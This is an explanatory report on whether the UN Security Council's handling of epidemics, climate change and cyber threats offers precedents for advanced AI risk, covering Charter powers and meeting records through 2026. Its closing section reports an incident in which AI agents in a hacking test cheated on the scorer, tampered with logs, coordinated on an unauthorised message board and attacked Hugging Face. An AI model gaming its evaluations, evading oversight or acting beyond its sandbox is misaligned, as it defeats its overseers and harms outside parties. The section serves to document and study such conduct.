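# How far health, climate and cyber precedents fit advanced AI risk at the UN Security Council

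## When can the Security Council treat something as a threat to peace?

The United Nations Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and the General Assembly, where every UN member state has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Most of the Council's work concerns wars, but its members have also taken up other dangers. They have treated epidemics as security threats, disagreed over climate change, and debated cyber threats without adopting a text devoted to them. Since 2023 they have met repeatedly on artificial intelligence (AI). How well the three older subjects predict what the Council can do about AI depends partly on politics and partly on the Council's legal powers.

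UN member states have no agreed definition of AI. In UN documents the term generally covers systems that learn, solve problems, make predictions and perform tasks that seem to need human-like intelligence, according to *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by the independent organisation Security Council Report. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, most of which private companies build. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and nobody can readily stop them. UN advisers have already raised scenarios of "uncontrollable or uncontainable systems".

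### What the Charter allows

The Council's powers come from the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation. Under Article 24, member states give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf, within the UN's purposes and principles. Under Article 25, they agree "to accept and carry out" its decisions, so a decision binds even states that voted against it or had no seat on the Council at the time. The General Assembly, by contrast, can only make recommendations on questions of peace.

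The Council needs little to start looking into a problem. Under Article 34 it may investigate any dispute, or any situation "which might lead to international friction", to determine whether it is likely to endanger international peace if it continues. Under Article 35 any member state may bring such a dispute or situation to the Council, even one that does not affect it. A non-member state may bring only a dispute to which it is a party, and must first accept the Charter's obligations to settle it peacefully. Under Article 11(3) the General Assembly may also call the Council's attention to a dangerous situation. Article 35 gives no such right to companies, laboratories or scientific panels, so their warnings reach the Council when a government or a senior UN official takes them up.

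Articles 34 and 35 belong to Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which gives the Council mild tools. The Council may call on the parties to negotiate, mediate or go to arbitration. It may also recommend a procedure or, under Article 37, terms of settlement. Most of this assumes identifiable parties to a dispute. A disagreement between two states over who ran a cyber operation would fit, but a general worry about a model that a company is still training fits badly.

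Chapter VII of the UN Charter allows the Council to order enforcement measures. Under Article 39, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then make recommendations or decide on measures under Articles 41 and 42. Article 41 covers measures without armed force, such as cutting economic relations, transport and "other means of communication". Article 42 covers action by air, sea or land forces if the Council considers that Article 41 measures would be inadequate or have proved inadequate.

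The ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995) examined these powers closely. The Council had set up the ICTY, the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in 1993, and a defendant, Duško Tadić, argued that it had no power to do so. Article 41 does not mention courts, but the judges answered that its list of measures is illustrative and that it excludes only the use of force. On that reading, the Council has wide freedom to devise new measures. Security Council Report notes that some lawyers already cite the article's phrase about means of communication as a basis for measures against digital networks. It is harder to settle whether Article 42, which refers to air, sea and land forces, could also cover forcible action by cyber means.

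Article 2(7) also matters a lot for AI because it bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". On its face, that covers much of how a government licenses and supervises companies at home. The same paragraph exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, but not everything in that chapter counts as enforcement. The ICTY judges pointed out that provisional measures under Article 40, which ask the parties to hold off while the Council decides what to do, are not enforcement and so stay subject to the bar. The Council would therefore have a clear legal basis for making an unwilling government restrict a data centre only if it took a decision under Article 41 or 42.

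### "A threat" and "likely to endanger"

Council resolutions use two similar phrases that echo different parts of the UN Charter. "A threat to international peace and security" echoes Article 39 and Chapter VII, while "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" echoes Chapter VI. The Council used the "threat" wording for the Ebola outbreak in Africa in 2014 and the "likely to endanger" wording for COVID-19 in 2020. COVID-19 killed far more people, so the choice of wording clearly does not reflect how much harm a disease causes.

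Once the Council has found a threat to the peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force, and Article 2(7) no longer protects the target from those measures. If it says only that a situation is likely to endanger peace, it can investigate, appeal and recommend under Chapter VI.

A finding of a threat to international peace does not by itself require states to do anything. The ICTY judges explicitly said that the Council may make the finding and then continue with recommendations, as if it were still acting under Chapter VI. If the Council declared AI a threat, states' obligations would depend on whether it decided that they shall do something or merely encouraged them to.

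### A political judgement with few legal limits

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. The ICTY judges thought that an act of aggression was "more amenable to a legal determination" but that a threat to the peace was "more of a political concept". However, they reasoned that because the Council is an organ of a treaty organisation, its findings must at least stay within the UN's purposes and principles.

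In a separate opinion at the ICTY, Judge Li argued that the tribunal should not review the Council's resolution at all. He wrote that judges are trained only in law and have little experience of international politics, and he called their review "imprudent and worthless". His colleagues disagreed, but they reviewed the decision only because they had to be sure of their own jurisdiction. They also quoted the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, as saying that it has no general power of review or appeal over the decisions of UN organs. The limits on the Council are real, but courts have few occasions to apply them.

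Đipalo argues in *The Security Council's Non-Determination of a Threat to the Peace* that Article 39 creates an obligation, and that the Council broke international law when it did not determine the situation in Iraq in 2014 to be a threat. The wording gives this some support, since it says the Council "shall determine" the existence of a threat. But "shall" may equally mean that the decision belongs to the Council, without requiring a particular answer, and no court is in a position to order the Council to make a determination. If Đipalo is right, the Council would have to determine that a grave enough danger from AI is a threat to the peace. The ICTY's reading, under which no amount of evidence compels a finding, fits the Council's practice better.

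Al-Jbori (2026) takes a more cynical view in *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?*, arguing that Article 39 works "less as a legal standard than as a voting outcome" because findings follow the interests of the five permanent members. This slightly overstates their control, since a finding also needs the votes of at least four elected members, but it is hard to fault as a prediction of when the Council will *not* make a finding. Al-Jbori opposes a fixed definition because a rigid threshold would cope worse with new kinds of crisis, and argues that the Council instead lacks criteria that would make it harder to defend staying silent on some crises.

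### Why the kind of technology does not matter

The drafters signed the Charter in June 1945, about six weeks before the first use of an atomic bomb in war, and it does not mention nuclear weapons. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the ICJ considered the General Assembly's question of whether their use could ever be lawful. The court held that the Charter's provisions on force apply "to any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed", and added that the Charter neither expressly prohibits nor permits any specific weapon.

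Lawyers treat this as the standard authority for reading the Charter as neutral between technologies. But the court was discussing Article 2(4), which prohibits the threat or use of force, Article 42, and Article 51 on self-defence. It was not discussing Article 39, and an AI system that escapes its developer's control is not obviously a use of force by anyone. Security Council Report makes the wider claim that the Charter's main provisions on peace and security concern effects, whatever the means. That seems right for Article 39, because the article names no means.

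Because of this neutrality, no state can argue that the Council lacks power over AI because the drafters had never heard of it, or that AI belongs before the Council just because it is new and powerful. Someone must show how AI affects, or could affect, peace between or within states. The properties of a technology still count as evidence. In the same opinion, the ICJ said that it had to take account of the unique characteristics of nuclear weapons, including their capacity to harm future generations.

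Governments have so far confirmed the neutral reading mostly for military uses, but frontier AI is largely a civilian product. The General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on military AI is based on the view that the Charter applies throughout the life cycle of such systems. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a September 2026 paper from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, lists what AI means for Article 39 findings among the questions that remain underdeveloped.

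### How the idea of a threat widened

The Charter's text on threats to the peace has not changed since 1945, but the Council has come to apply it more broadly. On 31 January 1992 the Council met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government and issued a statement. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992) states that "non-military sources of instability in the economic, social ...". Advocates of a broader agenda have cited this sentence ever since.

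The next sentence, which gets much less attention, assigns the solution of these matters to the UN membership as a whole, "working through the appropriate bodies". The leaders called economic and ecological instability a threat but left the response to others. They treated weapons of mass destruction differently, agreeing that their spread "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" and committing the Council's own members to prevent the spread of technology for researching or producing them. It is hard to say which approach fits AI, since a frontier model can look like a broad social disruption or a dangerous technology that spreads, depending on who is describing it.

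In later practice, the Council expanded the meaning of "threat to the peace" most in cases where people were already fighting. In 1995, the ICTY judges treated it as settled that a purely internal war can be such a threat, citing the Congo in the early 1960s and the more recent cases of Liberia and Somalia. The Council has since also taken up transnational terrorism and some public health emergencies.

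International relations scholars use "securitization" to mean the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. An Article 39 finding is narrower, because the Council makes it by voting on a text at a particular meeting. Speeches can securitize an issue for decades without leading to that vote. Leaders listed ecological instability among the threats to peace in 1992, and the Council is still divided over climate change.

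### Votes, and what the Council can produce

Each of the Security Council's fifteen members has one vote. Procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting on a subject, need nine votes. Other decisions also need nine, but any permanent member can veto them by voting against. An abstention is not a veto. Article 27(3) makes an exception for parties to certain disputes.

The Council's forms of action are listed below, roughly from weakest to strongest. They can overlap, since the Council may address a general theme, find a threat and give orders in a single resolution.

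1. An Arria-formula meeting is an informal gathering that individual Council members call. It takes its name from Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador, who in 1992 could find no formal way for the Council to hear a visiting friar and so invited his colleagues to the delegates' lounge, as Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meetings* recounts. There is usually no record and no outcome. Such a meeting can still prepare the ground: Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2019) credits one in January 2019, on the financing of terrorism, with helping to prepare the debate at which the Council adopted resolution 2462 two months later.

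2. A formal meeting takes place under an agenda item, the heading for a country, a region or a theme, and leaves an official record. Because the decision to meet is procedural, no permanent member can veto the discussion. It commits nobody to anything beyond having spoken.

3. A presidential statement is a text that all fifteen members agree, like the one of January 1992. It has less legal weight than a resolution. Oddly, it can be harder to get, because an elected member can block it as easily as a permanent one can.

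4. A thematic resolution addresses a subject, such as the protection of civilians, instead of a single crisis. It needs nine votes and no veto. Its verbs are mostly soft ones (urges, encourages, calls upon), though later resolutions on particular countries often pick up its language.

5. An Article 39 finding is a passage in a resolution which determines that a threat to the peace exists. It changes what the Council may lawfully do and, taken alone, changes nothing that states must do.

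6. Binding measures are decisions that states have to carry out: an arms embargo, an asset freeze, a tribunal, or at the far end an authorisation to use force. They normally answer one crisis. In the ICTY judges' description, they are coercive for the culprit state and mandatory for all the others.

A legislative resolution is an unusual kind of binding measure in which the Council orders all states to adopt general laws, with no end date and no link to a single crisis. It would come closest to a world rule on frontier AI because the Council would not have to name a state at fault. Such a resolution needs nine votes in favor and no veto from any of the five permanent members.

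## How far did health, climate and cyber threats get, and how far has AI got?

On that scale, the Council has gone furthest with health and least far with cyber threats. It unanimously adopted the five resolutions on epidemics in the table below, and in one of them it found a threat to international peace. It has issued one presidential statement devoted to climate change and included a paragraph on it in a resolution about Lake Chad, but Russia vetoed a wider draft resolution. On cyber threats, the Council has only held meetings.

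The table lists votes in the order for, against, abstaining. Where the Council used a set phrase to describe the danger, the table quotes it.

| Date | Text or meeting | Vote | Status given to the danger | What the Council asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Health** | | | | |
| 17 July 2000 | Resolution 1308, HIV/AIDS | 15–0–0 | "may pose a risk to stability and security", if unchecked | More HIV prevention training for peacekeepers; voluntary testing and counselling for troops |
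| 18 September 2014 | Resolution 2177, Ebola in West Africa | 15–0–0 | "a threat to international peace and security" | Called on states to lift general travel and border restrictions and to provide medical help |
| 30 October 2018 | Resolution 2439, Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | 15–0–0 | No new finding about the disease; concern that insecurity was hampering the response | Condemned attacks by armed groups and pressed for safe access for health and aid workers |
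| 1 July 2020 | Resolution 2532, COVID-19 | 15–0–0 | "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" | Demanded a ceasefire in all conflicts on its agenda; called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days |
| 26 February 2021 | Resolution 2565, COVID-19 vaccines | 15–0–0 | Same phrase as in 2020 | Demanded a humanitarian pause for vaccination; called for cooperation on access to vaccines |
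| **Climate** | | | | |
| 17 April 2007 | Open debate, United Kingdom | None | None | Nothing |
| 20 July 2011 | Presidential statement, Germany | Consensus | "may, in the long run, aggravate certain existing threats to international peace and security" | Information on climate in the Secretary-General's reports, where it drives conflict |
| 31 March 2017 | Resolution 2349, Lake Chad | 15–0–0 | One factor among others affecting the region's stability | Stressed the need for risk assessments by governments and the UN |
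| 13 December 2021 | Draft resolution, Ireland and Niger | 12–2–1; Russia vetoed it | A factor that can worsen conflict | Would have asked the Secretary-General to build climate risk into conflict prevention |
| **Cyber** | | | | |
| From 28 November 2016 | Arria-formula meetings | None | None | Nothing |
| 29 June 2021 | Open debate, Estonia | None | None | Nothing |
| After June 2021 | Draft presidential statement, Estonia | None; Estonia dropped it | Concern about malicious use and its effects on peace and security | Would have stressed cooperation and responsible state behaviour |
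| 20 June 2024 | Open debate, Republic of Korea | None | None | Nothing |

### Health

The Council first treated a disease as a security issue in January 2000, when Al Gore, then US vice-president, chaired a meeting on AIDS in Africa. Resolution 1308 followed six months later. Its wording was conditional, and most of its requests concerned UN peacekeepers, whom the Council already deploys.

The Council went further in Resolution 2177 than in any other entry in the table, but it still used only soft language to ask for help and did not cite Chapter VII. A government that kept its border closed to travellers from Liberia would have ignored the Council's appeal without clearly breaching the Charter.

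In resolution 2532, on COVID-19, the Council did nearly the reverse. It described the pandemic in weaker terms but used a stronger verb, demanding an end to fighting in every conflict on its agenda, except for operations against the Islamic State, al-Qaida and other groups it lists as terrorist. It is arguable whether a demand made outside Chapter VII is binding. In its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the ICJ held that this depends on a resolution's wording, the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions invoked. The word "demands" supports reading resolution 2532 as binding, though the lack of any reference to Chapter VII counts somewhat against that.

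Either way, the Council's demand applied to warring parties. The Council did not order any government to change its own health policy. It called for equitable access to vaccines in 2021 but did not require any state to give up doses. This makes health a weak precedent for rules on how states supervise AI companies.

The Council can also stop treating a danger as a threat to international peace. It called the West African Ebola outbreak such a threat in 2014 but did not repeat that finding when Ebola spread in eastern Congo in 2018. It aimed resolution 2439, on the Congo outbreak, mainly at the armed groups that were attacking health workers.

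### Climate

The United Kingdom convened the 2007 debate, in which more than fifty delegations spoke, but it ended without a text. Germany obtained the presidential statement four years and three months later. The statement falls well short of calling climate change a threat to the peace under Article 39. It says only that the *possible* effects of climate change *may*, in the long run, aggravate existing threats.

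Resolution 2349 is mainly about Boko Haram and the humanitarian crisis around Lake Chad. Its paragraph on climate mattered because the Council could reuse it, and members later put similar language into resolutions on Somalia and Mali. Climate change became a normal part of the Council's work on several countries but gained little standing as a subject in its own right.

Ireland and Niger tried to generalise from those files with a draft resolution in December 2021. The draft contained no finding of a threat and would have imposed no duty on governments. Twelve members voted for it, three more than it needed. India and Russia voted against and China abstained, mainly arguing that climate change belonged in other UN bodies. Russia's veto blocked the resolution, which would have passed by twelve votes to one if Russia had abstained as China did.

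### Cyber

Spain and Senegal called the first Arria-formula meeting on cybersecurity in November 2016. The next was in May 2020, and members held four more by April 2024, on subjects such as attacks on critical infrastructure and harm to civilians. Security Council Report counts 23 meetings on technology of all kinds between 2016 and 2025 and says that nearly two-thirds took the Arria format, but its list has 13 Arria-formula meetings (a little over half), one other informal session and nine formal meetings. The list includes every permanent member except Russia as an organiser or co-organiser.

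The Council's second open debate on cyber threats was more practical than its first, but neither produced a text. In June 2021, when members met by video under Estonia's presidency, speakers mostly restated positions from the General Assembly's talks on cyber security. In June 2024, many discussed concrete cases and the Council's existing work, including sanctions, peace operations and non-proliferation. Some argued that cyber threats could fall within the Council's mandate if they endangered international peace.

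The United States convened another briefing in November 2024, on ransomware attacks against hospitals, in which criminals lock a hospital's data and demand payment. It took place under the agenda item "Threats to international peace and security", but members made no finding and held no vote.

Estonia's draft presidential statement failed even though it would have imposed no obligations. After the 2021 debate, Estonian diplomats consulted the other members one at a time. According to Security Council Report, the draft expressed concern about the malicious use of information technology, noted that existing international law applies to states' use of it, and welcomed the General Assembly's work. Members broadly supported those aims but disagreed over the wording on international law, and some feared that a Council text would pre-empt the Assembly, so Estonia dropped the draft.

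Members have also discussed particular incidents. In March 2020 Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States raised a large cyberattack on Georgia under "any other business", an item in the Council's closed consultations that lets a member raise almost any subject. They then told the press that Russian military intelligence was responsible, which Russia denied. In September 2024 the Council met formally on Lebanon, under its existing Middle East agenda item, after pagers and other devices exploded there. Lebanon attributed the attack partly to cyber operations.

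Governments have rarely asked the Council to do more about cyber threats. Security Council Report reviewed their letters to the Council about cyber incidents and found that few mention Article 39 and that the senders have generally not asked for a meeting. Cyber threats therefore sit so low on the scale partly because victims have chosen cautious language. We cannot tell from this record what the Council would do if a state reported a devastating cyberattack and asked for a finding under Article 39.

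### The October 2024 statement on science

According to Security Council Report, by March 2026 the Council had adopted only one text on technology as a subject in its own right, a presidential statement on the impact of scientific developments on peace and security. Switzerland prepared for it with an Arria-formula meeting on science in May 2024, drafted the text, and convened the briefing on 21 October 2024 at which the Council adopted it.

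In the statement, the Council affirmed that scientific developments must be consistent with international law, including the purposes and principles of the Charter. It recognised that science can advance the UN's work on peace, development and human rights. It noted that scientific fields are converging, which may speed up new capabilities and bring promise and risk. It stressed international cooperation and help for countries with less scientific capacity, and took note of the General Assembly's work.

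The Council promised to "take into account scientific advances more systematically", but only where appropriate, in line with its mandate, and as far as the advances affect international peace and security. It did not create an agenda item, a reporting schedule or a body to carry out the promise.

The count of one depends on how another statement is classified. In August 2021, during India's presidency, the Council adopted a presidential statement on technology in peacekeeping, which Security Council Report lists under peacekeeping. That seems reasonable, since the statement is about how missions use tools such as data analysis. Even so, the Council has agreed on technology twice, once as general science and once as equipment for its own missions. Neither time did it treat technology as a danger it must control.

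The 2024 statement is also the closest thing to a Council text on AI. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists it among the UN documents on the subject, although it describes the statement as covering only science, technology and innovation. By agreeing to the statement, China, Russia and the United States each accepted that scientific advances can be the Council's business, but they have not agreed that any particular advance is.

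### AI since 2023

AI reached the Council's formal agenda faster than cyber threats did. Members held informal meetings on cyber threats for more than four years before the first open debate on them. The first meeting on AI, in July 2023, was a formal briefing. Members had earlier held broader meetings on technology. China organised an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies with Kenya and Mexico in May 2021, and the United States convened a formal briefing on technology and security a year later.

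| Date | Convenor | Format | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Formal briefing | No text |
| 19 December 2023 | Albania and the United Arab Emirates | Arria-formula meeting on disinformation and hate speech | No text |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Formal briefing | No text |
| 4 April 2025 | Greece, with France and the Republic of Korea | Arria-formula meeting | No text |
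| 24–26 September 2025 | Republic of Korea | Formal open debate | No text |
| 31 December 2025 | Slovenia, with France, Denmark and Greece | Written statement outside any meeting | A statement by four members, not by the Council |
| 2 September 2026 | Council president in the chair (France) | Informal interactive dialogue | No text reported |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Formal briefing at ministerial level | No text reported |
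| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Formal open debate | No text reported |

The September 2025 debate was the Security Council's third formal meeting on AI, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Republic of Korea first planned a briefing but changed it to an open debate, in which states outside the Council can speak. President Lee Jae Myung chaired. The United Nations' press release, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, lists eight other presidents and prime ministers among the speakers, a rare turnout for a subject without a Council text of its own.

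Three months later, Slovenia initiated a joint statement with France, Denmark and Greece. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, points out that the four recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and promised to follow what AI means for it, but took no position on AI governance. She considers this a useful way to keep the subject open without a fight over jurisdiction. That may be right, but the statement committed only those four governments, and Slovenia made the commitment on the last day of its two-year Council term.

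The informal interactive dialogue of 2 September 2026 was closed. All Council members attend such dialogues and the Council's president chairs them, but the programme of work does not list them. According to *Aware but Unwired*, the Center on International Cooperation's September 2026 paper on AI and the Council, members discussed practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. The Center expects the least resistance on this aspect of AI.

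France's briefing three weeks later was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France's foreign minister chaired. The briefers were Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the chief executives of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* for the technology site The Next Web.

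*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, includes statements from all five permanent members but no agreed text. France convened the meeting, but its minister looked to a wider process than the Council, asking governments to draw up rules together within the UN framework and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI.

Latvia's open debate on 24 November 2026, chaired by Latvian president Edgars Rinkēvičs, returned to a broader theme, conflict resolution in a time of rapid technological change. VietnamPlus' *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026) reports that representatives of 85 states and six international organisations took part, along with the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross and a vice-president of Microsoft. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports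 that Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council it had a special duty to keep technological competition from destabilising peace. But he pointed to the General Assembly's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel for common baselines on frontier AI.

AI may have entered a Council text on terrorism. On 11 September 2026, as the Council marked 25 years since the attacks on the United States, Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) carried a UN News report that members were set to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Talks over its language on new technology had reportedly been tense. Such a statement would address terrorists' use of AI but would not change the status of AI itself.

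### AI's place on the scale

The Security Council has made one Article 39 finding on health, with no clearly binding measures attached. On climate change, it has issued a presidential statement and included language in country resolutions, while a thematic resolution failed only because of a veto. Cyber threats have got as far as formal meetings. AI had also got that far by late 2026, and cyber is clearly the subject it most resembles.

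Council meetings on cyber threats and AI also work in similar ways. Both subjects come up under "Maintenance of international peace and security", a heading that a Council president can use for almost any theme. Neither has its own agenda item or a regular report to bring it back automatically, so each meeting depends on a member wanting to hold it. The agreed text nearest to either subject is the October 2024 statement, which names neither as a threat. When the Council as a whole does not make a statement, a few members speak jointly, as three did over Georgia and four did over AI.

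AI has attracted more senior attention in less time. Its first open debate came 26 months after its first formal meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation, speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier. But cyber is ahead in that members have discussed specific attacks by name. The September 2026 briefing on AI followed a summer of incidents involving AI agents, but it was still about the technology in general.

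A more hopeful reading is that AI is where climate change was between 2007 and 2011, when the Council had debated the subject but not yet agreed a presidential statement, and that a statement on AI will follow. Nothing in the record rules this out. If AI moved at climate's pace, counted from the first formal meeting on each, the Council would agree a presidential statement on AI by October 2027. Cyber's pace can't be used to project a date, because cyber still had no statement by March 2026, nearly five years after its first open debate.

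## How concrete was the harm when the Council acted?

The Council's mild wording on COVID-19 and the figures from the day of each vote count against one explanation for AI's low place on that scale, which is that its dangers are still too speculative. On this view, the Council acts on epidemics because people are dying, and it will act on AI once AI does comparable damage.

### Three epidemics on the day of the vote

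When the Council adopted resolution 1308 on HIV/AIDS in July 2000, the disease had already killed 18.8 million people. The UN's joint programme on AIDS (UNAIDS) had published that figure a month earlier in its *Report on the global HIV/AIDS epidemic* (2000). In 1999, 2.8 million people died of AIDS and 5.4 million caught HIV. By the end of that year 34.3 million people were living with the virus, 24.5 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. In 16 countries more than a tenth of adults under 50 had it, and in Botswana 35.8% did. UNAIDS was already warning that in some parts of the world AIDS was "rapidly becoming a security crisis too", though resolution 1308 used much more cautious wording.

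Ebola had killed far fewer people than AIDS when the Council called it a threat to international peace and security. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Ebola Response Roadmap Situation Report* (2014), published on the day of the vote, counted 5,335 cases and 2,622 deaths in West Africa up to 14 September. The *Epidemiological update* (2014) from ECDC, the European Union's disease agency, gives 2,630 deaths because it includes eight in Nigeria. By either count, AIDS had killed about 7,000 times as many people by the time of resolution 1308.

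But Ebola was spreading fast. WHO found that 45% of all cases had appeared in the previous 21 days. Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, told the Council that cases were doubling every three weeks, which was close to the 24 days or so implied by WHO's totals. The rate varied widely by country. *The Ebola epidemic is ongoing in West Africa*, by WHO researchers, estimates the doubling time at 15.7 days in Guinea, 23.6 in Liberia and 30.2 in Sierra Leone. A week after the vote, WHO had raised its total to 6,263 cases and 2,917 deaths.

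The affected countries could not keep up with the Ebola outbreak. Liberia's 315 treatment beds met less than 20% of the need, and its burial teams were handling 10 to 15 bodies a day. Across the region, 318 health workers had caught the disease and 151 of them had died. A Médecins Sans Frontières health worker told the Council by video from Liberia that people were "sitting at the gates of our centres, literally begging for their lives" (UN press release, 2014).

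The Council also acted fairly early in the outbreak. *Managing emerging transnational public health security threats* reports that WHO had counted 28,646 cases and 11,323 deaths by March 2016. More than three-quarters of the deaths therefore came after the resolution.

COVID-19 had killed 508,055 people by 1 July 2020, when the Council adopted resolution 2532, according to WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020). Countries had reported 4,188 of those deaths in the previous 24 hours, more than the total Ebola had killed in West Africa when the Council adopted resolution 2177. Cases were growing by about 1.6% a day, fast enough to double in roughly six weeks. Yet the Council described the danger of COVID-19 in weaker terms than it had used for Ebola.

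WHO's country table also shows that several countries at war had reported few COVID-19 deaths when the Council demanded a ceasefire. Syria had reported 9, Libya 24, South Sudan 38 and Yemen 313. The Council's five permanent members had together reported about 214,000, or 42% of the world total. Countries at war probably missed many deaths because they tested few people, but the Council was clearly not responding to a measured catastrophe in war zones.

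Growth rate predicts the Council's wording a bit better than deaths do. But Ebola was doubling in about three and a half weeks and COVID-19 in six, and that gap seems too small to explain the difference in wording.

Other features of the Ebola case probably mattered more. The presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had written to the Secretary-General on 29 August asking for a coordinated international response. The Council already had Liberia on its agenda and had adopted a resolution on it three days before resolution 2177. In resolution 2177, members recognised that the outbreak "may exceed the capacity of the governments concerned to respond" and warned that an uncontained outbreak could lead to civil unrest. The US representative said that 130 countries had co-sponsored the text, more than for any earlier resolution. The affected governments wanted help and could not cope alone,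 and the Council did not have to blame anyone. Three epidemics are too few to tell which of these features was decisive.

### Cyberattacks that governments reported

Victims of cyberattacks have usually blamed another state. Georgia wrote to the Council on 21 February 2020 about a large attack the previous October that hit government bodies, courts, media outlets and private companies. It asked the international community to react but did not formally request a meeting. Security Council Report found that members seem to have first considered an open briefing. They settled on a closed discussion, partly because of the scale of the incident and partly because some had reservations about meeting in public. They held it on 5 March, more than four months after the attack.

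Albania went further in September 2022, when it told the Council that it had cut diplomatic relations with Iran over a "heavy cyberattack" on its government's digital infrastructure. Iran categorically rejected the accusation. Breaking off relations closely fits the "international friction" that Article 34 allows the Council to investigate, but Albania's letter did not lead to a Council decision.

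The devices that exploded in Lebanon on 17 and 18 September 2024 did much more harm than either attack. Lebanon reported civilian deaths, mass injuries and severe strain on its hospitals. It asked for an emergency meeting, Algeria pressed for one, and the Council met on 20 September. Several members stressed that malicious digital operations can cause physical harm. Russia, which usually wants cyber matters kept in the General Assembly, suggested that Lebanon use the Assembly's directory of national contact points to establish what had happened. The Council made no finding about cyber threats.

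The Lebanon case is a weak test of how the Council treats cyber harm, since explosives caused the deaths and the attack took place during an armed conflict that the Council was already following. The case does show that a deadly incident and a direct request can lead to a meeting within two days.

The Council has also met over an incident that killed nobody. In September 2025 Poland asked for a meeting over reports that Russian drones had entered its airspace, and the Council held an emergency briefing two days later. In that case, physical objects had crossed a border and the affected state had asked the Council to meet, which Georgia had not formally done.

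### Why victims rarely invoke Article 39

In the letters that Security Council Report cites, governments write about violations of sovereignty and threats to national security. None of the letters, including those from Georgia, Albania and Lebanon, calls the incident a "use of force" or an "armed attack", the Charter's terms for the gravest hostile acts.

One reason is that cyber operations are hard to attribute. Digital evidence is often scattered across several countries, and attackers can hide their location or plant false clues. Even when investigators trace an operation to a device, they may not learn who ordered it. Because a public accusation can have diplomatic and legal consequences, many governments want strong evidence before they accuse another state.

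Governments also disagree about when a cyber operation is serious enough to count as an armed attack and so allow self-defence. If a state sets a low threshold in its complaint, others may later apply the same standard to its own operations. A victim that accuses a permanent member, as Georgia's supporters did, knows that the member will veto any request for enforcement.

These reasons better explain why victims avoid the language of force than why they avoid Article 39. The Council can find a threat to the peace without identifying a culprit, as it did with Ebola. A government could ask it to treat attacks on hospitals or power grids as such a threat without saying who was responsible. Governments seem not to do this because their letters are mainly meant to accuse someone.

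Concrete harm has not been enough for the Council to treat a cyberattack as a threat to the peace, though neither Georgia nor Albania asked it to.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 resemble cyberattacks in their effects but not in their origin. The best-documented one began in July, when OpenAI was running agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) through a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

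Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in his summary of the case that the agents found a universal way of cheating on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they posted more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents appear to have been trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

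Stanciuc reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, an average of more than two a minute. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI then let in outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt was on contract to it. METR was not paid for the work. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI's redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions.

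Outside checks of this kind make the case much stronger than a company's word alone, but they had limits. OpenAI chose which dates counted as part of the incident, and six days is a short time to study 1,200 agents. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze, so even the agents' own records are imperfect evidence. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

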